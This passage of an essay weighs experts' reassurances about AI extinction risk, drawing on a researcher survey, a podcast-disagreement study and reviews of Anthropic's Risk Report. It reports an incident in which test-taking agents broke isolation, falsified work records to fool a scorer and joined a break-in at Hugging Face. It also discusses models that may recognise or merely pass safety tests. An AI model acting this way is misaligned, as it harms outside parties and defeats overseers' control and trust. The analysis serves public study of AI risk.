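The comparison with growing bombs identifies a real difference between AI and nuclear physics, but the historical claims are weaker. The supplement says that roughly 100 out of 100 Manhattan Project scientists would have called global thermonuclear war a substantial risk of catastrophe. Nobody polled them, and they would not have needed a mature science of bombs to agree that a nuclear war would be terrible. Disagreement was not a reliable sign of safety in the 1930s either. Physicists were divided over whether atomic energy was feasible until shortly before fission was discovered, and the first reactor ran four years after that discovery.

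If AI is an immature field, that also weakens confident predictions of disaster. The supplement concedes that disagreement among experts does not establish the book's thesis that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence. The supplement's most defensible claim is that the lack of consensus is not evidence that all is well.

According to the same page, Hinton usually puts the chance that AI will kill everyone at 10% to 20%, but his independent estimate is above 50%. He has explained that he quotes the lower figure because other experts are less worried. Averaging his public figure with LeCun's therefore counts the opinion of people like LeCun twice.

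### The experts' motives

LeCun told Forlini that many people who work on AI safety "usually have an agenda to push". He meant effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has devoted much of its effort to AI risk. He said its followers inside AI companies suffer from paranoia. Jordan told Cerf that young employees who resign know they will attract attention, and that resigning lets them feel virtuous and important.

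LeCun has a commercial interest of his own. His company builds world models for industry (Constantin, 2026, *'I think he's completely deluded'*), and it gains if customers believe that language models are a dead end. That interest is more relevant to his claims about the limits of today's AI than to his claims about extinction. But he was making similar criticisms of language models years before he founded the company, so the business cannot be the only reason for them.

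Each side can point to the other's motives, so motives barely help a novice decide whom to trust. They help more when someone speaks against his own interests, as Hubinger did.

### A survey of 111 researchers

Three famous men are a small sample of expert opinion. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference, and surveyed the 111 (about 10%) who responded, all of whom work in AI. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, most of whom came from a fellowship programme that also funded the survey.

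Field asked how well the respondents knew four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety. He then asked how far they agreed with nine statements. Some results were:

- 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.
- 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI.
- 43% agreed that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks.
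- 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about.
- 35% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly.

At least 20% must have agreed both that people overstate the risks and that researchers should worry about them. Many sceptics in the sample were evidently less certain than LeCun.

The respondents knew much less about safety than about machine learning. All of them were familiar with machine learning algorithms, but 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the technical name for Hinton's worry about subgoals. Those who knew the concept were less likely to think the risks overstated. Similarly, 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, thought that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

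Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. This would support Yampolskiy's claim that most AI experts are not experts in safety, and would be a reason to discount their reassurances.

But the survey cannot show whether researchers became worried before or after learning the safety terms. Those who already find the danger plausible have more reason to read about it than those who find it silly. People who can define transubstantiation are probably more likely than average to be Catholic, but teaching other people the word would not necessarily convert them. Worried researchers also popularised most of the safety terms, so knowing them is partly a sign of belonging to that group.

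The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was also weak, at −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The safety researchers, about ten people at most, were far more worried than everyone else and knew the terms better, so they alone could have produced much of the correlation. Nine in ten of the people Field emailed did not reply, and he acknowledges that those already interested in safety may have been more likely to answer, so the 77% who want researchers to be concerned may be an overestimate.

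One part of the survey comes closer to testing whether sceptics are calm because they haven't heard the arguments. Field assigned each respondent at random to read one of four short passages and then asked about the statements again. Three passages warned about technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. If sceptics were calm for that reason, reading the warnings should have made them more worried. Their answers moved slightly in that direction, but too little for Field to rule out chance. Respondents' favourite passage was Russell's "Myths and Moonshine", which tells the story of Rutherford and Szilard, but it did not measurably change their minds.

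Only 87 people reached this part, about 22 for each passage, and a few minutes of reading teaches people little. The result is therefore weak evidence against ignorance as the main explanation. The survey also found that the most worried respondents were slightly less familiar with machine learning, so each side could argue that the other lacks relevant knowledge.

### Where the two sides part

A novice who knew exactly what the experts disagreed about could at least judge which of them was likely to know the answer. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), first posted in December 2025, used language models to analyse what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast had said about AI. The models broke each guest's reasoning into premises and sorted these into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. They then compared optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and identified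 pairs of premises that could not both be true.

For existential risk, the models compared 9,182 pairs of arguments, and the conclusions conflicted in 82% of them. The models traced these conflicts to root disagreements, meaning those that did not depend on any other. About 40% of the roots were causal claims, 26% were forecasts, 19% were facts about the present, and 11% were values. Facts were the most common kind of premise in the guests' arguments, but they caused far fewer disagreements than would be expected from their number.

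LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about what AI can do now. They disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure. LeCun reasons that every technological breakthrough has led to countermeasures, and he expects personal AI assistants to block manipulative AI as spam filters block junk mail. Yampolskiy answers that people would get no second chance after extinction.

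These results are limited because podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts and may not state their real reasons. Language models did nearly all of the sorting, although two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 chains of reasoning they checked. However, Koçak and colleagues note that an earlier project, which brought opposing experts together for months of discussion, also traced the dispute mainly to forecasts and causes.

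AI's pioneers have the most practical experience with how present systems work, which the two sides mostly agree about. The two sides disagree about events that nobody has yet observed, where Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting expert intuition do not hold. Being a pioneer therefore adds less authority in this dispute than it seems to.

### LeCun's explanation of the July break-in

Outsiders could compare a pioneer's account of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face with an independent one. LeCun blames leaky sandboxes. He told Forlini that the incident was "totally preventable" and that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do".

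OpenAI let three researchers examine the agents' messages and recorded reasoning. Two came from METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and the third from Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents had been taking a test of hacking skill. OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they looked for ways to fool the scoring program. About 700 then joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

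LeCun was right that the isolation failed, but at best half right about the instructions. OpenAI had asked the agents to complete their tasks, and they joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside those tasks. They were doing what OpenAI had asked only in the loose sense that they were trying to get a passing score.

If LeCun means this looser sense, he is describing what Hinton fears. Ma quotes Hinton as saying of present AI systems that "their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them". Breaking into another company's computers to pass a test is the kind of subgoal he warns about. The two men agree fairly closely about what the agents did, but disagree about whether better engineering can keep such behaviour harmless.

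The investigation also qualifies Hinton's emphasis on concealment. The agents tried to falsify records of their work, but mostly to fool the automatic scorer. In a summary of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

The investigation cannot settle whether better sandboxes would be enough, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded assessing how well the safeguards worked. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. LeCun could be right that a well-designed sandbox would have stopped these agents, but such a sandbox might still fail to contain more capable ones.

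The three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, which supplied the data and could redact the findings. They also had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read most of the material. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should trace such behaviour to its causes, including any training that rewarded it, and examine whether the planned remedies would work. That could take weeks or months.

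### An assurance that outsiders reviewed

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is much easier to examine than LeCun's remarks because it sets out its case in numbered claims. The first part covers misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its makers did not intend. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment it does not know about is very unlikely. It also lists ways it could be wrong. For instance, models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, or their abilities might change suddenly as they grow.

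Anthropic concluded that the risk was low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, points out that Anthropic had rated the same risk "very low" in its previous report. The new report covered only February to July.

In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one. Material Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

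A conclusion can be correct even when the argument for it is inadequate, as in the first safety report on the Brookhaven collider. With AI, though, the reason for agreeing with the pioneers' reassurance will not last, because companies are working to make their models more capable.

METR's reason is also close to that of LeCun, who told an audience in Seoul that present AI is not smart enough to control humanity. The review therefore supports his assurance about existing systems but not his confidence about later ones.

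METR had reached a similar verdict in May, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the danger that AI might automate research and development (METR, 2026). It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but its own later tests of the model were what persuaded it. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the July models had been low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

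Outsiders cannot fully check METR's reasoning either. The October review was brief and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it removed nothing. METR had much more access for the November assessment, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help its competitors.

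The physicists' report on atmospheric ignition was secret for decades, so the public could not check it. But nitrogen behaves the same way in every laboratory, and any country with an accelerator could have measured the reactions itself. By contrast, evidence about how a company's unreleased models behave is available only inside that company.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that discussion of auditing AI companies has advanced further than the science. Companies seldom make safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI would try to escape human control. A model that does well on a test of good behaviour may only have learned to pass the test. An auditor could confirm that a company had followed its own procedure without learning whether the procedure detects the danger.

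Until that science exists, a novice can ask a reassuring expert what observation would change the expert's mind. A large enough reaction rate for nitrogen would have refuted Konopinski, Marvin and Teller. LeCun could answer by naming an ability or a kind of behaviour he is sure AI will not show by a certain date, and saying what he would conclude if it did. Hinton could do the same for his warning.

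### Four reassurances compared

Teller and his colleagues had a strong motive to find that their bomb was safe, but other physicists could check their reasoning, so the motive mattered less. Rutherford had less reason to reassure anyone, but he was still not a reliable judge of discoveries that nobody had made. The scores below are based on what a well-informed person could have known at the time, not on what happened afterwards. The last column covers claims that superintelligence will not threaten humanity, such as LeCun's and Jordan's, but not assessments of particular models.

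| Test | Rutherford on atomic power, 1933 | Ignition report, 1946 | Teller on fallout, 1958 | Dismissals of AI risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can others check the argument? | Partly: his method, but not future ones | Yes, with access to the report | Partly: the doses, but not the harm | Partly: claims about present systems |
| Do other experts agree? | Divided | Yes, those who studied it | Divided | Divided |
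| Is the expert qualified on this exact question? | Partly | Yes | No: it was mostly biology | Doubtful: perhaps nobody is |
| Is he free of motives to reassure? | Mostly | No | No | Often not |
| Has he been right about similar questions? | Too few cases | Too few cases | Too few cases | Mixed |
| Could he learn from feedback? | Not about future discoveries | Partly: from other nuclear reactions | No | No |
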